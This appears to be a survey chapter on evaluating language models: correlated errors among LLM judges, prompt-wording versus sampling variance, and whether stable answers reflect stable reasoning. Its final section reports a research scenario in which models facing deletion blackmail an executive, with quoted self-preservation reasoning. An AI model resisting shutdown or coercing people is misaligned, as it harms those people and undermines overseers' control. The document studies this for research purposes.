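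Human annotators are not fully independent either. Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels for each item and found that ten annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By the formula, nine annotators would be worth about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes, or 1.6 to 2.5 times as many as the nine models. The comparison favors people because it counts the most common human label as correct, even if most people make the same mistake.

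### Newer judges and a different target

Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones give much the same result. Li and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language datasets and found that the 32 were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. On a fourth dataset, in which judges decided whether online comments were toxic, a different set of 32 models was worth 1.7 effective votes.

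The count also depends on what the committee is supposed to match. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose "entailment", 30 choose "neutral" and 10 choose "contradiction". Every judge should choose "entailment" if the target is the majority label, but the votes should split 60/30/10 if the target is the range of human opinion. Li and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would, on average, come as close to the full human distribution as the 32 models did. They got 2.3 labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. With an unlimited number of similar models, they calculated that these figures would rise only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

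### When a committee still beats its best member

Earlier studies were more favorable to committees. Kohli attributes the difference to Verga and colleagues comparing their panel with the average judge, which a committee easily beats, as Kohli's own did. This explanation is incomplete, because Verga and colleagues also reported each member's results. On simple factual questions, their panel roughly matched its best member, so the two studies largely agree on that comparison.

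A committee with a low effective number of votes can still be more accurate than its best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling products for online shops, used 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. Their votes were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the committee was more accurate than any single judge. Whether a committee beats its best judge depends largely on how far that judge is ahead of the others. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well ahead, and weaker judges often outvoted it. On MNLI, the nine judges were similarly accurate, and voting did not reduce accuracy.

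### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Models other than judges also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards. One leaderboard had tested 349 models and the other 71, each on over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

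| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even students who had never met would pick the same ones more often than random choice predicts. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with chance. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture, than otherwise similar pairs did. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

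More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be because better models are converging on the same misconceptions, or because the answer keys contain mistakes. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and good models will tend to agree on the true answers to those questions. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

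Shared errors distort scores when one model marks another. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as the judge, with its answers as the key for all the other models. The judge gave weaker models scores that were too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A committee whose members share an error would make the same mistakes in marking.

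Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this on the same pair share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

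### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models can also give similar answers when there is no correct one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, where 1 is the same meaning. The average score between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto about success and wealth.

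The original comparison made these figures look more striking than they are. Its baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range. Some excess similarity remained, as pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

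Neither study includes a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. People might also choose "time is a river" often, since it is an old metaphor.

Jiang and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to evaluators. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from models, including four used as judges. The models' scores correlated less strongly with the human ratings when the answers were similar in quality and when the people disagreed with each other. Part of the lower correlation among similar answers is expected, because there is less real difference to detect.

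The causes of this similarity are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping training data, or train on text from other companies' models. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that shared architecture and company contribute, but all the features they measured explain only a third to three fifths of the variation between pairs of models. No one has yet trained models with and without a suspected cause and compared their errors.

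### Agreement about models and agreement about texts

Judges can agree almost perfectly on which models write best and still disagree about individual texts. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks at each of 11 temperatures, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.99. Across individual texts by the same model, the correlation between two judges' scores averaged only 0.72.

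The study had three judges score each model's outputs, with the judges set to 11 different temperatures, to test whether randomness in the judges explains their disagreement. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the models that wrote the texts ran at a higher temperature. Song and colleagues call agreement stable across temperatures, but their figures are mixed. In their comparison of two scoring methods, the average correlation under ordinary scoring fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0 to 0.52 at 1.

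Averaging should produce much of the gap between 0.99 and 0.72, which they call a paradox. Each model's average covers 100 texts, so errors on single texts largely cancel. The models also ranged from ones that often wrote nonsense, with an average score of 1.2 out of 10, to one that averaged 7.8, and any competent judge would put those in the same order. The correlation for single texts covers only one model's work at a time, where quality varies less. Still, a committee that ranks models well may be unreliable for grading one essay.

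The study's main claim is that judges often agree because they reward the same surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. In one example, all three gave high scores to a business plan for a tutoring company in China, and none accounted for the government's 2021 ban on such companies. Song and colleagues then made the judges set out relevant knowledge and write scoring criteria from it before grading. GPT-5.1 gave the plan 3.7 out of 10 and Claude gave it 6.5, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. This method lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's.

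The method also changed the scoring criteria, so lower agreement doesn't prove that the earlier agreement was shallow. When each judge wrote its own criteria independently, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.25. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as "style" and "structure", raised them to 0.54 and 0.70. Two committees' levels of agreement are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same criteria. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which method gave more accurate scores.

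### What makes a committee more diverse

The usual advice is to choose judges from different companies, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model. Kohli found a much smaller difference on MNLI, where the correlation was about 0.44 within families and averaged 0.39 between them. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The best judges also tended to fail on the same difficult items, and keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families gave an effective number of votes of 1.93, compared with 2.09 for the average group of seven.

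Even when mixing families lowers the correlation, it may not prevent many shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two judges are both wrong. If they have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of r, the rate is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of items. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In the study's tests on 15 models, one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower between families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another method,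 the correlation was also lower between families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Changing the settings for the whole committee made little difference to the effective number of independent opinions. It stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5. Asking for a chain of thought lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the committee's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. All nine judges received the same change each time, so these tests don't show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt.

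Choosing members by how they err has worked better. Kohli found that removing DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large 3 slightly increased the effective number of votes, because their errors overlapped so much with the others'. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the committee's accuracy by 1.3 points. Li and colleagues compared every possible committee of five or seven from their 32 models. In all eight combinations of dataset and committee size, some committees were both more accurate and more diverse than the one with the most accurate models.

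Li and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which swaps out up to two of the most accurate models. Choosing the swap that added the most diversity without losing accuracy raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. It also brought the committees' votes closer to the range of human opinion, by an amount equivalent to 11% to 33% more human labels. They chose and tested these committees on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. An evaluator who uses this method needs one set of labeled items to choose the members and another to measure the result.

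## Repeating one prompt compared with rewording it

Sampling one prompt many times averages out random variation, but it doesn't reveal bias caused by the prompt's wording. If a phrase nudges a model toward one answer, it does so in every sample, so the bias can only be detected by rewording the prompt. Similarly, someone who reads a dial from too far to the left will see the needle too far to the right, and averaging twenty readings from the same position won't correct the error.

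Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions from international surveys of values. One asked how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at settings meant to remove randomness, and ten repeats of one prompt gave identical answers. They then changed the tone of the opening instructions and the description of the person the model should answer as. Claude gave a different number in 25 of the 29 other versions. Repeating the original prompt without those settings could have revealed sampling variation, but not the effect of the wording.

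### Two kinds of reliability

Psychologists have long measured two kinds of reliability separately. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's scores match when they take the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely their scores match on two equivalent versions of a test with different wording. The counterparts for language models are sampling stability, which is how similar the results are when an identical prompt is repeated, and perturbation stability, which is how similar they are when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter.

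According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 are common benchmarks for human tests, and one well-established personality questionnaire reaches 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports much higher figures for models, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. But the comparison favors the models, because people's moods and circumstances change over eight weeks, while each run of a model starts afresh from the same text.

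Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses generalizability theory to show that high agreement between runs can overstate how reliable a grade is. In a simulation, three models used four wordings of one marking scheme to grade 120 short texts, five times each. The five runs of any one model and wording agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single grade was only 0.74 when the choice of model and wording counted as sources of error. Running the same prompt five times raised reliability to 0.78, while using four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. Kishore made up the data, so the figures illustrate the mathematics and are not evidence about real models.

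### How much of the variation comes from the wording

To separate the effects of wording and sampling in real models, an evaluator has to both reword and resample the same questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), using four models and about 400 questions from three tests, which covered facts, common misconceptions and school mathematics. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording.

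On the misconceptions test, two of Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings 17.2% of the time. Halving these rates gives the variances, so the total variance within a question is about 0.086, of which 0.033 comes from sampling and the other 0.053, or 62%, from the wording. With W wordings and R runs of each, the variance of a question's average result is

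wording variance/W + run variance/(W × R)

| Answers to one question | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 0.086 |
| One wording, ten runs | 0.056 |
| Five wordings, two runs each | 0.014 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 0.009 |

If an evaluator wants to know how the model handles a question however people phrase it, ten runs of one wording remove only about a third of the variance, while ten wordings remove nine tenths. Repeating one prompt is the right test for a company that will only ever use that prompt.

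Using five different wordings of each question, instead of sampling one wording five times, also lowered the share of questions that a model got right every time, by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. It raised the share with at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Repeating one prompt therefore overstates how dependable a model will be for people who phrase questions their own way, and understates what it can do with a favorable wording.

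The share of variance due to wording can be much larger or smaller than 62%, depending on what the evaluator measures and which prompts the test includes. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the choice among ten prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas, and repeated sampling accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompt choice accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Most of the ten prompts were not equivalent, though, and one told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The minor rewordings, including one with spelling errors, led to about the same originality scores as the basic prompt.

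Wording's share of the variance also shrinks when results are averaged over many questions, because a wording that hurts on one may help on another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four wordings of the instructions for the knowledge test MMLU. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the overall score.

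### One gamble in many versions

The most detailed recent comparison of sampling and perturbation stability concerns attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens (points in a game, not pieces of text) and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. They repeated each of the eleven choices 50 times.

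The results give a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a model values as much as the gamble. If a model prefers the gamble to a sure 7 tokens, prefers a sure 9 to the gamble, and is evenly split at 8, its certainty equivalent is 8. The gamble's expected value, or average payout, is 10 tokens, so this model is risk-averse: it would give up 2 tokens on average to avoid the uncertainty. Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the share of sure choices at each amount and took the point where it crossed 50%. A model that always picks the higher expected value, and takes the sure 10 when the two are equal, switches to the sure amount between 9 and 10. Its certainty equivalent is therefore about 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral.

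They then changed the order of the two options, the format of the answer, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or in separate conversations. They also tested 37 versions that reworded the prompt or laid it out differently. To test the effect of adding a sentence, they used 31 versions, including the unchanged prompt. The table shows the results in tokens, and **higher numbers mean less stability**.

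| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated sampling) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Rewordings | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The paper's figures show that Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models on every measure, but its text describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models".

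The first row also uses a different measure. It is a standard deviation, while the other rows give the largest difference between any two versions, after leaving out the most variable fifth of the rewordings and added sentences. Even by chance alone, a largest difference tends to exceed a standard deviation, so 1.459 against 0.312 doesn't mean that presentation matters nearly five times as much as sampling. But chance can't explain Opus 5's results. Mikaelson and colleagues calculated the 0.312 by multiplying the standard error of the certainty equivalent by the square root of the number of repeats. If that number is 50, the standard error is about 0.04 and chance would typically separate two versions by about 0.06 tokens, whereas reversing the options changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95.

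### A stable preference or a stable procedure?

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 15 OpenAI models, from the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5.6. Both kinds of stability mostly improved from one generation to the next. The models also became more risk-neutral. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

They suggest that one change explains the other. A model that multiplies 20 by 0.5 and compares the result with the sure amount will get the same answer however the prompt is worded. In support of this, the earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason in writing and when all the sure amounts appeared together. Both conditions make the calculation easier.

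A later part of the study complicates the explanation by comparing older and newer models from seven families, mostly on realistic scenarios. The older models usually calculated the expected value too, but details of the scenario more often overrode it. If the models' written reasoning is a fair guide, the main change was in how often they followed the calculation, rather than in their ability to do it.

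A model that values every token equally and a model that runs a quick calculation make identical choices on this gamble, so a near-zero score can't distinguish them. The difference matters for predicting what a model will do, and harder gambles might reveal it. If the odds were 37% and 63%, with several possible prizes and no room to reason, a model that depends on calculating should become erratic, while the choices of a model with a settled attitude to risk should still reflect that attitude. The study used only gambles with even odds.

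Another test keeps the calculation easy and changes the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues did this with gambles whose expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash's discount rose from about 5% to 15%. The prompt stated the expected value, so difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain these changes. Both models had been almost perfectly stable in the token game, but neither followed a single rule everywhere.

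Models can also be stable when they don't maximize expected value. They were cautious when the worse outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, and rewording these scenarios moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range between the best and worst outcomes. When the worse outcome was fewer trips or less revenue, with no stated consequence, rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are stable when a situation points clearly to a single rule, whichever rule that is. This is a hypothesis, since there were only three scenarios of each kind, but it fits the results better than the idea that each model has a fixed attitude to risk.

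### Which changes should not matter?

Any measure of perturbation stability depends on which changes are made to the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues added the sentence "It is a Tuesday", which should make no difference. Another added sentence said that the model's tokens would convert to computing credits, which is arguably a reason to seek more of them. Two of the supposedly equivalent rewordings said that the model's goal was to maximize its tokens, so a model that becomes less cautious after reading them is following an instruction.

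Even Opus 5's largest figure is open to this objection, because showing all eleven sure amounts together gives the model information about the range of offers to expect. The paper's appendix gives this as a reason to present choices separately. Changes in the model's answers when the options are reversed are harder to defend, since the order gives no information about their value.

Questions with an answer key allow a clearer test. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change to a prompt as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. They attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to such changes, which include typing errors and extra spaces. However, they ran each version only once, so that figure includes sampling variation and is an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

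Rewording a prompt can also change a model's score without changing what the model knows. One of Messing's wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded this wording because equivalent prompts must ask for the same answer format. Counting the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring methods, and finds that accuracy varies less across paraphrases when a language model grades the answers.

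For grading, Kishore advises settling the marking scheme first, then varying only things like the order of the descriptions, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before any data are collected. A version that adds a criterion is a different test. Asking for a single overall grade instead of five separate ones arguably also creates a different test, since it made some of Sunkavalli's essay judges harsher and others more lenient. Choosing the versions in advance also prevents an evaluator from dropping inconvenient ones later.

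### When the answer should change

A sensible answer often depends on context, and a model that ignores context will look very stable. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when the tokens were its own and 7.98 when it was choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases. Many people would want an adviser to take fewer risks with their money than with its own. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore use a separate term, consistency, for sameness across larger changes like this one, and accept that more consistency is not always better.

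*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests the effects of both rewording and severity in one experiment. Nine models acted as agents in three dilemmas, including whether to intervene in a chemical leak without approval. Each dilemma had five levels of severity, with five paraphrases at each level. In the leak dilemma, severity ranged from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. Paraphrasing should leave the rate of intervention unchanged, while greater severity may change it in only one direction.

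They ran every combination 100 times and subtracted the variance that sampling alone would produce. With 100 runs and a rate of 50%, sampling gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest difference between two paraphrases at the same level of severity was 99 points, so in that case the wording almost completely determined what the model did.

A model that never intervened would pass both tests, since its behavior would not change with the wording or reverse as the leak got worse. Libert and colleagues therefore added versions in which everyone affected wanted the same action and every relevant authority permitted it. In those versions, a model that still did the opposite was making a mistake, however stable its answers were.

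## Whether stable answers show stable reasoning

If a model gives the same answer on every run, however the prompt is worded, this suggests but does not prove that it reaches the answer by the same reasoning each time. The difference matters for predicting how the model will handle new questions. If it reaches a right answer by a different argument each time, a small change in the problem may be enough to make the answer wrong.

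### Three things that could be stable

"Reasoning" can mean the text a model writes or the computation that produces its answer. An evaluator could therefore ask about the stability of three things:

| What could be stable | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The final answer | Count how often the samples agree |
| The written chain of thought | Compare the claims each sample makes on the way to its answer |
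| The process that causes the answer | Change part of the text, or the model's internal state, and see how the answers change |

Inferring a stable process from a stable answer usually requires assuming that matching answers come from matching arguments, and that the argument a model writes down leads it to the answer. Suppose a student memorizes the answer key to an exam and then makes up some working for each question. The student's answers will be stable, and the working may be too, but the working didn't produce the answers.

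### One answer, several arguments

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. It calculates 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and answers $15. They call this a silent reasoning failure because a test that marks only the final answer counts it as a success.

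They propose separate measures for answers and arguments. Answer consensus is based on the entropy H of the answers:

answer consensus = 1 − H / log(number of different answers)

It is 1 when all the samples agree and 0 when they split evenly. Reasoning stability looks only at the samples that gave the most common answer:

reasoning stability = 1 − average distance between pairs of chains

A program measures the distance between two chains of thought by splitting each into single claims, lining the claims up in order and testing whether each claim implies its counterpart. The distance is 0 if the chains make the same claims and 1 if they share none.

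Suppose five samples all answer $15. Three subtract correctly, and two make the false subtraction and add the adjustment. Answer consensus is 1. Suppose also that chains of the same kind are identical and that the distance between a sound chain and a flawed one is 0.8. Six of the ten pairs then have a distance of 0.8, and the other four have a distance of 0. The average distance is 0.48, so reasoning stability is only 0.52.

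Reasoning stability would be 1 if all five samples made the same false subtraction, and it would be lower if two samples gave different but equally valid proofs. The measure therefore detects variety in the arguments, which may or may not be a problem. Shukla and colleagues combine it with checks on whether each step is valid and whether changing a step changes the answer.

The paper reports no results, so it is not yet known how well the full score finds silent failures. Shukla and colleagues plan to test it on two sets of mathematics problems, using 2,400 responses that people have checked.

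Matching answers can come from different arguments. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a sum with many nested minus signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −99,999 in all five samples, but the correct answer is 100,001. In four samples, the model miscounted the minus signs, and in the fifth it misread how the terms were grouped. However, each sample used a different style of prompt, such as a request for a self-check or for simpler analogies, so repeating a single prompt might have produced less varied reasoning.

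*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) presents a method for deliberately finding such cases. It makes small changes to a question until the model's reasoning goes wrong but its final answer stays right. A test of perturbation stability that compared only final answers would rate the model as perfectly stable on these questions. Because the method optimizes for this mismatch, its results show that the mismatch can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

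### Opposite answers, one argument

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) looked at the reverse case, in which a model changes its answer but not its reasoning. Eight models answered factual questions after seeing a document that gave a false answer. In one version, the models had already answered once before they saw the document. In another, the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

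In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer in one version and rejected it in the other. The two chains of thought in these cases had an average similarity of 0.784, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average was only slightly higher, at 0.817, when a model made the same decision both times. Chains about unrelated questions averaged 0.140.

One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, who was a politician according to the document. In both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and also taught the guitar. It then suggested in one version that another Seki might have been a politician, and rejected the document's claim in the other.

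The 96% figure probably understates how much the reasoning changed. The similarity score depends heavily on the topic, and Shukla and colleagues warn that scores of this type can be high even for contradictory claims. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. Those phrases show which source the model relied on, and that is arguably the reason for its decision. The remaining text is mostly facts about Seki, which should be the same whatever the model decides.

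The paired answers also came from different prompts, so the different instructions may have caused the different answers. An evaluator would need to sample one prompt repeatedly and compare the reasoning chains that reach opposite answers to find out whether the same argument can lead to both.

The result also differed between models. GPT-4o's reasoning changed with its decision, with similarity 0.132 lower for opposite decisions than for matching ones, although this comes from only 12 pairs. Three of the models also wrote internal reasoning before the explanation that users see. In pairs with opposite decisions, the internal reasoning had a similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.787 for the explanations. Most of that gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For that model at least, the explanations seem to have obscured differences in the internal reasoning.

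Jeripity Venkata concludes that people who monitor models should pay attention to stated confidence instead of the argument. In six of the eight models, lower confidence was associated with accepting the false document, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.23 in magnitude, so confidence accounted for about 2% to 5% of the variation in decisions. For the two versions of Claude, the overall correlation was close to zero.

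### Continuing from the middle of a chain

Resampling from inside a chain of thought can show whether part of the text affected the answer, which can't be learned by comparing finished texts. The evaluator keeps the text up to some point and has the model write the rest many times, as Bigelow and colleagues did at single tokens.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, use the same idea to define the stability of a partial chain:

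stability = continuations that reach the original answer / all continuations

Suppose a chain ended with the answer 80. If the evaluator keeps only the first quarter of the chain, samples 128 continuations from there, and 96 of them also end with 80, the stability at that point is 0.75. A value near 1 early in the chain means the remaining text seldom changes the answer.

Bachmann and colleagues found that a model's answer can stop changing as early when it is wrong as when it is right. Their evidence is example curves from two small Qwen models on competition mathematics, but other studies give similar results. *Concise-9B* (2026), a paper on shortening a model's reasoning, reports that 65% to 67% of the text came after the answer had stopped changing in chains that ended with a right answer, and 59% in chains that ended with a wrong one.

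*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures. Before any reasoning, the right option scored slightly higher on average (0.285) than the wrong option the model later chose (0.268). By a quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option scored higher, and it stayed higher until the end.

Right answers that form early can be just as durable. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a small model continued from 90 points at which it already had the right answer, and 94.4% of the continuations ended correctly. When researchers inserted a sentence with a wrong answer and a claim to have found an error, 93.6% still ended correctly.

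Resampling gives some information about whether an answer is correct. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) removed the last quarter of each chain of thought and had the model write it again, using five models and four sets of mathematics and science problems. Depending on the model and problem set, the model reached the same answer again 45% to 96% of the time when the original answer was right, and 14% to 62% of the time when it was wrong. The rate was higher for right answers in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this, because the comparison used only problems on which the model had given both right and wrong answers.

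This is stronger evidence than Bachmann and colleagues' example curves, but the two findings are compatible. Wrong answers are less stable on average, but many are still stable enough to look right.

Iwase and colleagues use the difference to improve voting. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one appears in a share π of the samples. It comes back with probability r_C after resampling, and the wrong one comes back with probability r_W. When an answer changes, each side gets one vote and the votes cancel out. The right answer therefore wins in the long run if π × r_C is greater than (1 − π) × r_W, which is the same as

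π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

On a set of science olympiad problems, the rates for the model GPT-OSS-120B were 66% and 22%. At those rates, the right answer would need only about 25% of the samples to win, compared with more than 50% under ordinary voting. This threshold is only a guide, because real problems have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between problems.

Resampling can also expose lucky guesses. Bachmann and colleagues examined reasoning chains in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had correctly answered a competition problem that it didn't always solve. In 20% of them, the model had less than a 5% chance of reaching the right answer until the very end, so the earlier reasoning had contributed almost nothing to it. The larger Qwen3-32B had no such cases on the same competition.

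### Which sentences change the outcome?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used resampling to test whether the reasons a model gives for a decision cause that decision. The test used a simulated scenario from earlier research in which a model handles email for a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that an executive plans to delete it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair.

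Some of the models' chains of thought include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader could easily conclude from these that a wish to survive led to the blackmail.

Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1. For every sentence, they cut the chain just before it and generated 100 continuations. A judge sorted the continuations into six categories, from accepting the deletion to explicit blackmail.

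Removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model often writes something similar a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the chain. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. They then compared the outcomes of chains that never returned to the idea with those of chains that kept the sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With only two possible outcomes, a divergence of that size would correspond to the blackmail rate falling from 80% to 77% or 78%.

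Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. This is less surprising, since a sentence about emailing the executive to threaten him is almost the decision itself.

Counting final answers could show how often a model chooses blackmail, but not what leads to it. Resampling can support a causal claim because a model's next token depends only on the text so far and on chance. If two large groups of continuations share the same text until they differ at one sentence, and they end in blackmail at different rates, the difference must come from that sentence or from what the model writes after it.

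Checking only which sentences accompany which answers can be misleading. In a hiring experiment by the same team, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared with a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

Macar and colleagues also found that replacement sentences work better when they come from the model itself. Many earlier experiments used edits written by researchers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of changing a step from "5 + 3 = 8" apples to "5 + 7 = 12". The model may continue with 12, correct the error, or ignore the edit and continue with 8. If the model ignores the edit, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the original step didn't matter.

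In the blackmail scenario, handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The handwritten claim of an error in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* may have had little effect for the same reason, so its small effect is weak evidence that the model's answer could not be changed.

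The models may have had a tendency to protect themselves even though self-preservation sentences had only a small effect, because such a tendency could influence which plan a model chooses without ever appearing as a sentence. Macar and colleagues accept this and describe their finding as suggestive.

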